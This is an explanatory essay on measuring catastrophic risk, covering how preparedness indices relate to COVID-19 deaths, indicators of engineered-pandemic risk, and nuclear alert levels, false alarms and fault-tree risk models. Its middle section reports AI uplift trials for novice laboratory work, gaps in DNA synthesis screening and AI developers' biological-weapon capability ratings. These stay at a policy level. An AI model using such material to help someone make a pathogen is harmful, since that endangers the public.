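Countries with high preparedness scores usually have better records and older populations, both of which raise their reported death rates. The figures below are invented, but the reporting rates are close to those Ledesma and colleagues give for high-income countries (75%) and sub-Saharan Africa (9%).

| | Well-prepared country | Poorly prepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths per 100,000 people | 180 | 22 |
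| Share of deaths reported | 75% | 10% |
| Actual deaths per 100,000 | 240 | 220 |
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 20% | 4% |
| Deaths expected at those ages, per 100,000 | 240 | 88 |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The expected deaths are based on death rates in a reference country, where COVID-19 killed 50 of every 100,000 people under 65 and 1,000 of every 100,000 older people. In the well-prepared country, where 20% of people are over 65, expected deaths are 0.80 × 50 + 0.20 × 1,000 = 240 per 100,000. In the poorly prepared country, where 4% are over 65, they are 0.96 × 50 + 0.04 × 1,000 = 88. The well-prepared country did eight times worse on reported deaths, but almost the same once unreported deaths are included, and clearly better after also adjusting for age.

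In a 2023 study, Ledesma and colleagues applied this method to real data, using IHME's estimates of excess deaths and the United States as the reference country. Before they adjusted for age, the correlation between GHS scores and excess deaths was 0.11, which could easily be chance. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have lower mortality. When they also adjusted for national income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a drop of 0.21 in the ratio of actual to expected deaths, which averaged 1.79. Three of the eight researchers worked at NTI, which helps to produce the index.

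Their 2024 study separates the two corrections, using deaths in the first 300 days and adjusting for income. A GHS score 10% higher (55 instead of 50, for example) was associated with 9% more reported deaths, 1% fewer deaths after correction for under-reporting, and 10% fewer after adjustment for age as well. The 95% interval for the 10% figure just reaches zero. For the JEE, a score 10% higher was associated with 6% more reported deaths, 8% fewer after the first correction and 15% fewer after both, and the final interval excludes zero.

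The correlation between preparedness scores and death rates also depends on when it is measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look*, studied the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom, where records are good. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021. Studies from the first few months partly measured where the virus had arrived first.

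### How firm the corrected result is

The link between preparedness and lower mortality depends on whose estimates of excess deaths one uses. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated their 2023 analysis with estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, the link disappeared for the index as a whole, and only the risk environment category was still associated with lower mortality. IHME's estimates of excess deaths are generally two to three times the WHO's for countries that score below 40, most of which lack reliable death records.

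Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the WHO and *The Economist* rely too heavily on reported deaths. A study in Zambia supports this, finding that actual COVID-19 deaths were about ten times the reported number. But IHME also fills gaps in the data with a statistical model. If the model predicts more deaths in countries with weak institutions, which also tend to score badly, part of the correlation comes from the model.

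Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided most of this problem by limiting their analysis to 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher GHS scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but there was little sign of a link from 2022 to 2024. When they analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years. This suggests that GHS scores partly measure wealth and the institutions that usually come with it.

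Smaller groups also make a real link harder to detect. Ledesma and colleagues (2024) divided countries into four income groups. In every group, a 10% higher score was associated with fewer deaths after both corrections, with reductions ranging from 9 to 22% across the groups. None of the four results rules out zero on its own, but it would be somewhat surprising for all four to point the same way if preparedness made no difference.

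Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also adjusted for differences between countries, but found no meaningful link across 177 countries between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust and lower corruption were more strongly linked to fewer infections. The 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues partly supports this. The risk environment, the part of the index most strongly correlated with mortality (−0.59, compared with −0.25 for detection), mostly describes how well a country is governed rather than what it has done to prepare for a pandemic.

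### Islands

*The Global Health Security Index: Useful for guiding pandemic preparedness* summarises a study by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, who analysed 47 islands and 142 other jurisdictions separately. They used the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced, and allowed for income and corruption. Outside the islands, higher scores predicted lower excess mortality. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer. The full model, including income and corruption, explained 48% of the variation.

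The scores were not useful for predicting excess deaths on islands, which averaged 59 per 100,000 regardless of score, compared with 193 elsewhere. Many islands had closed their borders, which adds little to a country's score on the index. Countries score higher on its trade and travel restrictions indicator if they have not imposed such restrictions in past outbreaks. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, that indicator had almost no correlation with mortality (0.04).

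The 2025 study of control strategies by Boyd and colleagues supports this explanation. Longer border closures went with lower mortality in islands but not in other countries, and the link weakened when the researchers allowed for corruption. The five places that explicitly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) averaged 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than expected in normal times, while everywhere else averaged 167 more. Five cases are not many, and four of them are rich islands, but the difference is very large.

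*Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026), a blog post about this research, argues that analysts should be suspicious of results that contradict well-founded expectations. That is sensible, but if they examine only the unwelcome results, they will miss errors that favour the index. There is a good reason to separate islands from other countries, but it is one of many ways to divide them.

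### Whether an index has to predict

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, defend the indices even if they cannot predict deaths. Part of their argument is that, besides the problems with death counts, one cumulative total cannot represent a country's success, since a government might do well before vaccines arrived and badly afterwards. The total also leaves out the social and economic harm caused by controlling the disease.

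Stoto and colleagues' more important argument is that the JEE and similar tools exist to find gaps a country can fill, such as a lack of laboratories. Capacities like these are necessary for a good response but not sufficient, because leaders also have to use them and the public has to cooperate. Governments can hold one another to account for building laboratories but not for having good leaders. Stoto and colleagues add that prediction is a fair test only when causes have reasonably stable effects, as when a hospital's infection control reduces deaths after surgery.

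This is a good defence of the indices as checklists, because a health ministry that learns it has no emergency plan can write one, whether or not its total score predicts anything. But it does not justify using the total score to measure risk, as people do when they call the United States the best-prepared country in the world. The claim that the capacities are necessary also needs evidence. New Zealand had one of the best outcomes despite scoring 36.7 out of 100 for detection, and many islands did well with low scores. At least some of the listed capacities were apparently unnecessary for places that could close their borders.

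### One pandemic and a worse one

Because COVID-19 was a single pandemic, comparing the nearly 200 countries it struck can show whether the better-prepared ones lost fewer people, but not whether preparedness makes a pandemic less likely. Nor can it show how much lower the global death toll would have been if every country had scored ten points higher on preparedness.

The results may also depend on the virus. About 80% of COVID-19 deaths were among people aged 60 or over, which is why adjusting for age matters so much. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults, and a virus like that would hit young, poor countries harder. The results may not hold for a much deadlier pandemic either. The estimated 27.3 million excess deaths from COVID-19 are about 0.3% of humanity, and a pandemic that killed a tenth would cause roughly 30 times as many. Even well-prepared health systems might then collapse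 if doctors and nurses were dying or staying at home. Or preparation might matter more, because frightened people would follow advice that many ignored during COVID-19.

A milder pandemic can still provide stronger evidence against an index than for it. Suppose an index that works in severe pandemics has a 90% chance of showing a link with deaths in a milder one, and an index that does not work has a 50% chance because its scores also reflect wealth. Finding a link would multiply the odds that the index works by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), while finding no link would divide them by 5 (0.5/0.1). These probabilities are guesses, but the imbalance remains as long as wealth alone can often produce a link.

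Evidence from ordinary disease has the same limitation. In earlier work, Boyd and colleagues found that each 10 extra points on the GHS Index went with a 4.8% smaller share of deaths from communicable diseases. They also cite *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience* (Headley, Kim and Tozan, 2025), which found that higher scores helped to prevent falls in childhood vaccination between 2020 and 2022. Both findings are reasons to value preparedness, but they concern harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

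The lesson about borders may apply more widely, because even a highly lethal virus cannot kill anyone in a country it never enters. The lesson would not hold if the virus spread unnoticed before governments acted, or if an isolated country ran out of food or medicine.

### The four tests for disease metrics

During an epidemic, case counts usually rise and fall with the danger if testing does not change much. Between epidemics, they are almost useless for estimating the chance of a new one. In November 2019, the official count for COVID-19 was zero everywhere. Higher vaccine coverage reduces the danger from known diseases but barely changes it for a new virus. Higher preparedness scores probably indicate lower risk for mainland countries, but not for islands.

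None of these numbers is very sensitive to catastrophic risk. Countries detected fewer than 3% of infections in the first 100 days, when action could have prevented the most deaths. A preparedness score changes only when researchers publish a new edition, and the United States still ranked first in the 2021 edition of the GHS Index.

The GHS Index covers more than the other metrics because it includes laboratory safety and government effectiveness as well as hospitals. It also has questions about research that people could misuse, but comparing scores with COVID-19 deaths cannot show whether that part reflects the risk of deliberate release.

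Preparedness scores have been better tested than warhead totals and estimates of climate tipping thresholds, because researchers could compare them with a real disaster in almost every country. Better death records from poor countries would do more to settle the remaining dispute than another analysis of the same estimates. Measures of performance may be easier to test than scores. Springer Nature Communities, a site where researchers discuss their papers, describes the "7-1-7" target: seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to begin an effective response. Every outbreak tests whether a country can meet this target, although almost all outbreaks are small.

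## Indicators of the risk of an engineered pandemic

Disease statistics contain almost no information about the risk of a pandemic that somebody makes on purpose. None has ever happened, so the count is zero every year, however high the risk. Genetic engineering is about 50 years old, and by the rule of three, 50 years without a deliberate pandemic are consistent with any yearly chance up to about 6%. There is slightly more evidence about accidents, but one or two possible cases are too few to show whether the danger is growing. The influenza that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, so many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19.

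The risk of an engineered pandemic depends on who can make a pathogen capable of causing one and who wants to. Suppose, for illustration, that 30,000 people can, and that each has a one in ten million chance of causing a pandemic in a given year. The yearly risk is then 30,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.3%. If better tools raised the number to 150,000, the risk would rise to 1.5% without any change in the diseases hospitals report.

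Nobody can measure intent, so an indicator of access to the means of engineering a pandemic can show at most that the risk has multiplied, not how large it is. Even the conclusion that the risk has multiplied assumes that people who gain the means are as likely to use them as those who already had them.

### Who can obtain dangerous DNA

Laboratories that need a stretch of DNA usually order it from a company that makes it. Screening means comparing each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checking that the customer is legitimate. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen, estimates that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This is the usual headline figure, but it doesn't measure the share of companies that screen or the share of orders screened, for which there is no reliable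 worldwide figure.

A company's promise to screen orders also doesn't ensure that it will stop a dangerous one. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders that companies should have stopped, and 36 of 38 companies filled them.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set targets on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. By 2030, they want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to companies that screen, just meeting both targets would mean that 72% of companies (0.8 × 0.9) stop a dangerous order. The chance that five companies chosen at random would all stop it is only 19%. The share of companies that screen therefore overstates protection when buyers can try several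 companies. Reporting suspicious orders also matters, because on average more than three of those five companies would have noticed the order and could alert the authorities.

American policy may soon produce better data. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued rules for federally funded life sciences researchers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, they will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify customers and report flagged orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will run realistic tests on the suppliers and their screening software. The pass rates would be far more informative than a share of capacity.

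The rules take full effect only in October 2027, and they do not cover privately funded buyers. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market. Monrad and colleagues want published data to be vague enough that a bad actor can't easily tell which companies might let an order through, so it is safe to publish an overall pass rate but not a list of failures.

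### High-containment laboratories

A 2023 report from King's College London and George Mason University listed 51 biosafety level 4 laboratories, which are built for the most dangerous pathogens, in operation and 18 more planned or under construction. More of these laboratories would mean more places from which a pathogen could escape and more people trained to handle one. But they would also mean more vaccine research and safer conditions for work that might otherwise be done somewhere less secure, so it is unclear whether a higher count means more danger. The count leaves out level 3 laboratories, which number in the thousands and do much of the research on viruses that could cause a pandemic.

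Oversight of laboratories is more relevant to the risk than the number of them. In the 2021 edition of the count, only about a quarter of the countries with a level 4 laboratory scored well for biosafety and biosecurity on the GHS Index. But a country can score well for having a law even if nobody enforces it.

### Whether AI helps non-experts

AI could give more people the means to cause a pandemic. To measure this, researchers run uplift studies, in which one group works with AI models and another uses only the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the largest such trial in a real laboratory. In mid-2025 the nonprofit gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks with low-risk materials. Three core tasks together approximate the skills needed to make a virus.

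| Task | Success with AI and internet | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| All three | 5% | 7% |

The last row compares roughly four people with five, since each group had about 76 people. Active Site estimates that an average novice's success rate with AI is between 0.69 and 2.4 times the rate without it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in 2025, but it could not detect a moderate one.

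If success at each task in the table were independent of success at the others, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the other group would have completed all three. The actual figures were higher, so a few capable people probably account for most of the complete successes. AI's effect on these people matters more to the risk than its effect on the average novice, but a trial of this size provides very little evidence about it.

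Companies launched four new frontier models during the trial, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and helped to run the trial. METR recommends a trial about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, but METR considers finding people to run more trials a bigger obstacle than the cost. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations and finds that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice. Models have become more accurate since then, so the trial probably understates how much a current model would help.

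Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that on tasks done entirely at a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and outperformed experts on some tests. Studies like this are quicker to repeat than laboratory trials, but they leave out the practical work at which most of Active Site's participants failed.

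AI companies also rate their own models, and these ratings are more current. Anthropic uses two levels. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In November it judged Mythos 5.2 the same way. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 as High for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below Critical, its top rating, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

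A risk rating can stay the same while the danger rises. Graders estimated that the work expert teams did with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). None of the teams' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports, agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold but objects that Anthropic does not state what score would have met it. Thresholds can also change, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated one for new biological and chemical weapons. Outside testing helps, such as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability.

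### Surveillance, vaccines and protective equipment

Indicators of defence avoid the need to guess who might attack. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, collects sewage data from more than 1,000 sites, which by 2025 served around 40% of Americans. That figure overstates how well the system would detect an engineered pathogen, because most sites test for a short list of known viruses. Metagenomic surveillance, which sequences all the genetic material in a sample, could reveal an unexpected pathogen, but it covers far fewer places. Even for metagenomic surveillance, coverage matters less than how many people would catch the disease before the system detected it.

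The best-known measure for vaccines is the time from the publication of a pathogen's genetic sequence to the authorisation of a vaccine. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, leads an international effort to reduce it to 100 days. The United Kingdom was the first to authorise a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine, 326 days after scientists published the virus's sequence. The first volunteer had received a trial dose within about ten weeks, so most of the remaining time went on trials and manufacturing.

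COVID-19 may also have been an easy case, because researchers had already worked on vaccines for related coronaviruses. An engineered pathogen might have no well-studied relatives. The 100 days end at authorisation, and many poor countries waited more than a year after COVID-19 vaccines were authorised to get enough doses.

Protective equipment works against pathogens that nobody has identified yet, but the data on it are poor. In March 2020, American officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion respirators the country might need in a severe pandemic. Governments rarely publish current, comparable figures, and a raw total can include masks that have expired or do not fit. A better measure would be the number of days the supply could protect essential workers.

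### Laboratory accidents and state programmes

The US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, receives around 200 reports a year of possible releases. Most involve a worker's possible exposure inside the laboratory, and very few lead to illness. A worldwide review by Blacksell and colleagues in *The Lancet Microbe* found 309 laboratory-acquired infections and 16 escapes of pathogens between 2000 and 2021, though it could include only published incidents.

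Accident reports can rise even as accidents fall, if laboratories report a larger share of them. For example, if accidents fall from 400 a year to 300 while the share reported rises from 40% to 70%, reports increase from 160 to 210. Counting only confirmed infections per hour of work with dangerous pathogens would reduce this problem, because illness is harder to overlook than a torn glove. Infections can still be deliberately concealed, however. After anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade.

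The US State Department publishes an annual report on whether countries comply with arms control agreements. In recent editions, it concludes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and raises concerns about China and Iran. The report is one of the few indicators of intent, but intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated weapons programmes. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and secretly expanded its programme. Western governments learned its true scale only after a scientist defected in 1989. In 2003, the United States accused Iraq of having mobile biological weapons laboratories, which did not exist.

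### Expert estimates and the sceptics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which most participants did not expect until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore made 1.5% the better estimate. METR reports that the laboratory trial later led several people to lower their estimates somewhat.

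A threshold of 100,000 deaths is far below a catastrophe. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports forecasts from a 2022 tournament of the probability that a pandemic from an engineered pathogen will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 3% among biorisk experts and 0.8% among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. The experts' median is nearly four times the superforecasters', and individual answers vary more than the medians do.

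Taken together, the two expert medians also imply that human-caused epidemics would be much deadlier than past epidemics. At 0.3% a year, the expected number of human-caused epidemics with over 100,000 deaths is about 0.23 between 2022 and 2100. For the chance of a catastrophe to be 3%, roughly one in eight of these epidemics would have to kill a tenth of humanity. The Pareto curve for past epidemics gave about one in 225. Experts may believe that engineered pathogens would be that much deadlier than natural ones, but the medians may also be inconsistent, because the surveys asked different people in different years and few people keep such small probabilities consistent.

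*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* connects these estimates to uplift studies. In its model, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15%. This rises to 1.0% if AI helps plan attacks and adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. The increase adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the top of Active Site's range applied to the 7% who succeeded without AI, the gain would be about ten points, so the trial did not quite rule out an effect of that size. However, its tasks were easier than the ones in the model.

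Sceptics think the threat is overstated, and there is some historical support for their view. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed and it turned to nerve gas. Sceptics also argue that written instructions cannot replace practical skill, and that a state has little reason to release a disease that would spread to its own people. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance they gave engineered ones.

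Aum's failure is weaker evidence about people with better training. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent them. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, but the case shows that the same person can have both the skill and the intent to carry out a biological attack.

The main disagreement is over whether good advice can make up for a lack of practice, which sceptics doubt. Active Site's result supported the sceptics until Rodriguez and colleagues found that the advice had often been wrong. Repeating the trial with current models would be a fairer test. If novices still failed at the same rate with accurate advice, the sceptics would be largely right about novices. METR warns that trials with expert teams will be much harder to run.

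### The three most informative indicators

The pass rate of DNA suppliers in realistic tests would be the most useful indicator of access, because it measures whether a barrier works and can change within months. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues also expected barriers to reduce the risk greatly. Their median estimate was 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but 0.4% if AI companies also prevented people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. The new American rules do not yet meet the screening condition, because they leave out private buyers.

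Regular uplift trials come next, preferably with some trained biologists as well as novices. They come closest to measuring how many people have the means to cause an engineered pandemic, and a model can convert their results into a rough change in the probability of one.

The best indicator of defence is the number of infections that would occur before surveillance detected an unfamiliar pathogen, estimated separately for places with and without metagenomic sampling. It would apply equally to an attack, an accident and a natural outbreak. It would also be the only one of the three indicators of much use for judging the risk from a state programme, since a government can employ its own experts and make its own DNA. It therefore deserves the most weight from anyone who thinks states are the main danger.

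### The four tests for engineered-pandemic indicators

Most access and defence indicators have a clear relationship to risk, since better screening and faster vaccines reduce it if nothing else changes. The exceptions are the number of laboratories and the number of reported accidents, which can rise while the danger falls. The indicators vary more in how sensitive they are to change. Screening tests and uplift trials could detect a change within a year if repeated often enough, whereas Anthropic's rating stayed at CB-1 through several increasingly capable models.

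Coverage is poor because almost nothing measures intent. Supplier screening also misses DNA that people make on benchtop machines in their own laboratories, though the new American policy requires such machines to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised.

Researchers can validate only parts of these indicators. They can place test orders, run trials with harmless materials and check how early sewage sampling detects ordinary influenza. But the probability that someone with the means will attack, and the number of people who would then die, remain matters of judgement.

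## Warhead totals, alert levels and the chance of nuclear war

Nobody knows how many people could start an engineered pandemic, but only nine governments have nuclear weapons, and analysts can estimate the size of their arsenals fairly well. Arsenal size, however, has little to do with how a nuclear war would begin.

### The 12,187 warheads by status

SIPRI's world total combines warheads in very different states of readiness, which Kristensen and Korda list separately.

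| Status | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 3,912 | 4,012 | +100 |
| In central storage | 5,702 | 5,733 | +31 |
| Military stockpile (deployed plus stored) | 9,614 | 9,745 | +131 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 2,627 | 2,442 | −185 |
| World total | 12,241 | 12,187 | −54 |

The total fell only because Russia and the United States had about 265 fewer retired warheads than a year earlier. It would have fallen further if SIPRI had not added about 80 retired French warheads that were missing from its previous table. Dismantlement appears to be slowing, and new warheads may soon outnumber the ones that Russia and the United States dismantle. The total would then rise, even if nothing that year had made war more likely.

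Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 extra warheads in the stockpile, largely because SIPRI reassessed how many it assigns to shorter-range forces. China added about 20 warheads, and India and North Korea about 10 each. Russia also accounts for 78 of the 100 extra deployed warheads, again mainly because of a reassessment. The other 22 are Chinese and Indian, and SIPRI is unsure whether they are deployed.

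Just over half of the deployed warheads, between 2,100 and 2,200, are on high alert, meaning their missiles can be launched within minutes. Nearly all of them are Russian or American. Kristensen and McKinzie (2012), in *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), estimated that about 1,940 warheads were ready for use at short notice. SIPRI's world total at the start of that year was about 19,000. The total has since fallen by more than a third, while the number on high alert has stayed about the same or risen slightly.

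### Launch on warning

High alert lets a country launch on warning, which means launching a counterattack after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. A country would do this because missile silos cannot move, so an attack could destroy the missiles inside them.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes the US procedure for assessing a possible missile attack. Satellites would usually detect the attack first, from the missiles' hot exhaust. Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks, would hold a "missile display conference" to check whether the signal was genuine. If a second type of sensor, normally ground radar, also showed missiles, they would call a "threat assessment conference". If they had high confidence in the warning, they would call a "missile attack conference"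 and brief the president, who would have to decide whether to launch before the first warheads arrived.

A Russian land-based missile takes just under 30 minutes to reach the United States. According to Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, American crews need about 2 minutes to launch land-based missiles and 12 to launch those on submarines. That leaves 18 to 28 minutes to detect and assess the attack, brief the president and make a decision. The president would have at most 12 of those minutes. If a submarine fired from close to the coast, there might be no time to decide.

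The early stages filter out almost all false alarms. Between 1977 and 1983, NORAD held 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year but never more than two threat assessment conferences, and the United States is not known to have ever held a missile attack conference. The filter is weaker in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave intelligence about political tension the same weight as satellites and radar, and that any two of the three were enough for high confidence. Because a crisis would already supply the intelligence about tension, one faulty sensor could have been enough to produce high confidence in a false alarm.

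Russia may rely less on launch on warning. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a Soviet procedure in which leaders who received a warning could send a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders decided whether to retaliate. Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed launch on warning since 2020, but Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably not changed.

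China may be moving towards launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. A move to launch on warning could affect the chance of war more than the 20 warheads China added last year.

### Four false alarms

A near miss is an event that could have led to catastrophe but did not. The best-documented near misses involving warning systems happened in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995.

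On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed a large Soviet attack because software simulating one for a test had entered the live warning display. NORAD could not reproduce the exact fault afterwards. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, officers were sceptical from the start because tensions were fairly low and radar stations detected nothing, and the alert ended after about six minutes, when satellite data showed no missiles.

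On 3 June 1980, and again three days later, a NORAD computer replaced some of the zeros with 2s in routine messages about how many missiles the Soviet Union had launched. Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip. Bomber crews started their engines, but the warning sensors showed nothing unusual and commanders called off the alert. During either one of these false alarms or one in 1979, an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling President Carter when the aide called back to say other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates these calls to the 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to June 1980.

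The false alarm on 26 September 1983 came at a more dangerous time. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and NATO was preparing a military exercise (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, apparently because of sunlight reflected from clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false. His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar later showed nothing.

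In January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not gone far enough up the Russian chain of command, according to NTI's *Building Global Security by Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin and activated the case he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, reports that he had ten minutes to decide, but that observers quickly saw the rocket was heading away from Russia.

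Specialists disagree about how close these alarms came to causing a war. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that American and Russian missile crews each twice came close to launching. But Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* reports that Podvig and other experts on Russian forces consider the danger in 1995 seriously exaggerated. If Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, Petrov's superiors would also have had reasons to wait in 1983, even if he had told them the attack was real. The four cases are therefore better evidence of how warning systems fail than of how often a failure would lead to war.

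### A fault-tree model of war by false alarm

Engineers can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened by analysing the sequences of events that could lead to it, as Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, explains. A fault tree is a diagram of these sequences. Analysts multiply probabilities where several things must all happen, and add rates where any one of several causes would be enough. The simplest version for war by false alarm has only one branch:

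Yearly rate = serious false alarms per year × share of time in a crisis × chance that leaders judge the alarm real × chance that they then launch

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one serious false alarm a year and nuclear powers spend 5% of the time in a crisis. During a crisis, leaders have a 2% chance of believing an alarm and a 10% chance of launching if they believe it. The chance of a launch caused by a false alarm is then 1 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 a year. Halving any of these four values would halve the risk. The formula doesn't include the number of warheads, so scrapping half the world's warheads would change the risk only if it also changed one of the four values.

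Cutting the warhead total could lower the chance of nuclear war, depending on which warheads a country removes. A missile with several warheads can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, and Kristensen and Korda note that this puts pressure on leaders to launch early in a crisis. Removing such missiles might reduce the chance of a launch, but dismantling retired warheads would not.

In a preprint, Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model, with a range of values for each input. They included nuclear terrorism that looks like a missile attack, and minor alarms that officers fail to resolve in time. They ran the model once assuming that leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and once assuming that they would believe one only in a crisis.

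| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Leaders believe an alarm only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both countries lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

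Moving the submarines has such a large effect because it gives officers more time to identify a false alarm. If it takes them y minutes on average, and the time needed varies according to the exponential distribution that Barrett and colleagues assume, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is

P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

If y is two minutes, about 14% of alarms remain unresolved after four minutes, but only 0.7% after ten. Gaining those six minutes doesn't require dismantling any warheads.

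The absolute probabilities are much less reliable than the comparisons. Barrett and colleagues thought the most likely rate of crises between the United States and Russia was one in 50 years, with each lasting 13 to 30 days. That puts the two countries in a crisis 0.1 to 0.2% of the time, far less than the 5% in the simple example. Their estimate of the risk is still much higher than the example's, partly because they treat unresolved minor alarms as serious in a crisis. If both countries have minor alarms as often as NORAD did between 1977 and 1983, about 17 would occur in a three-week crisis.

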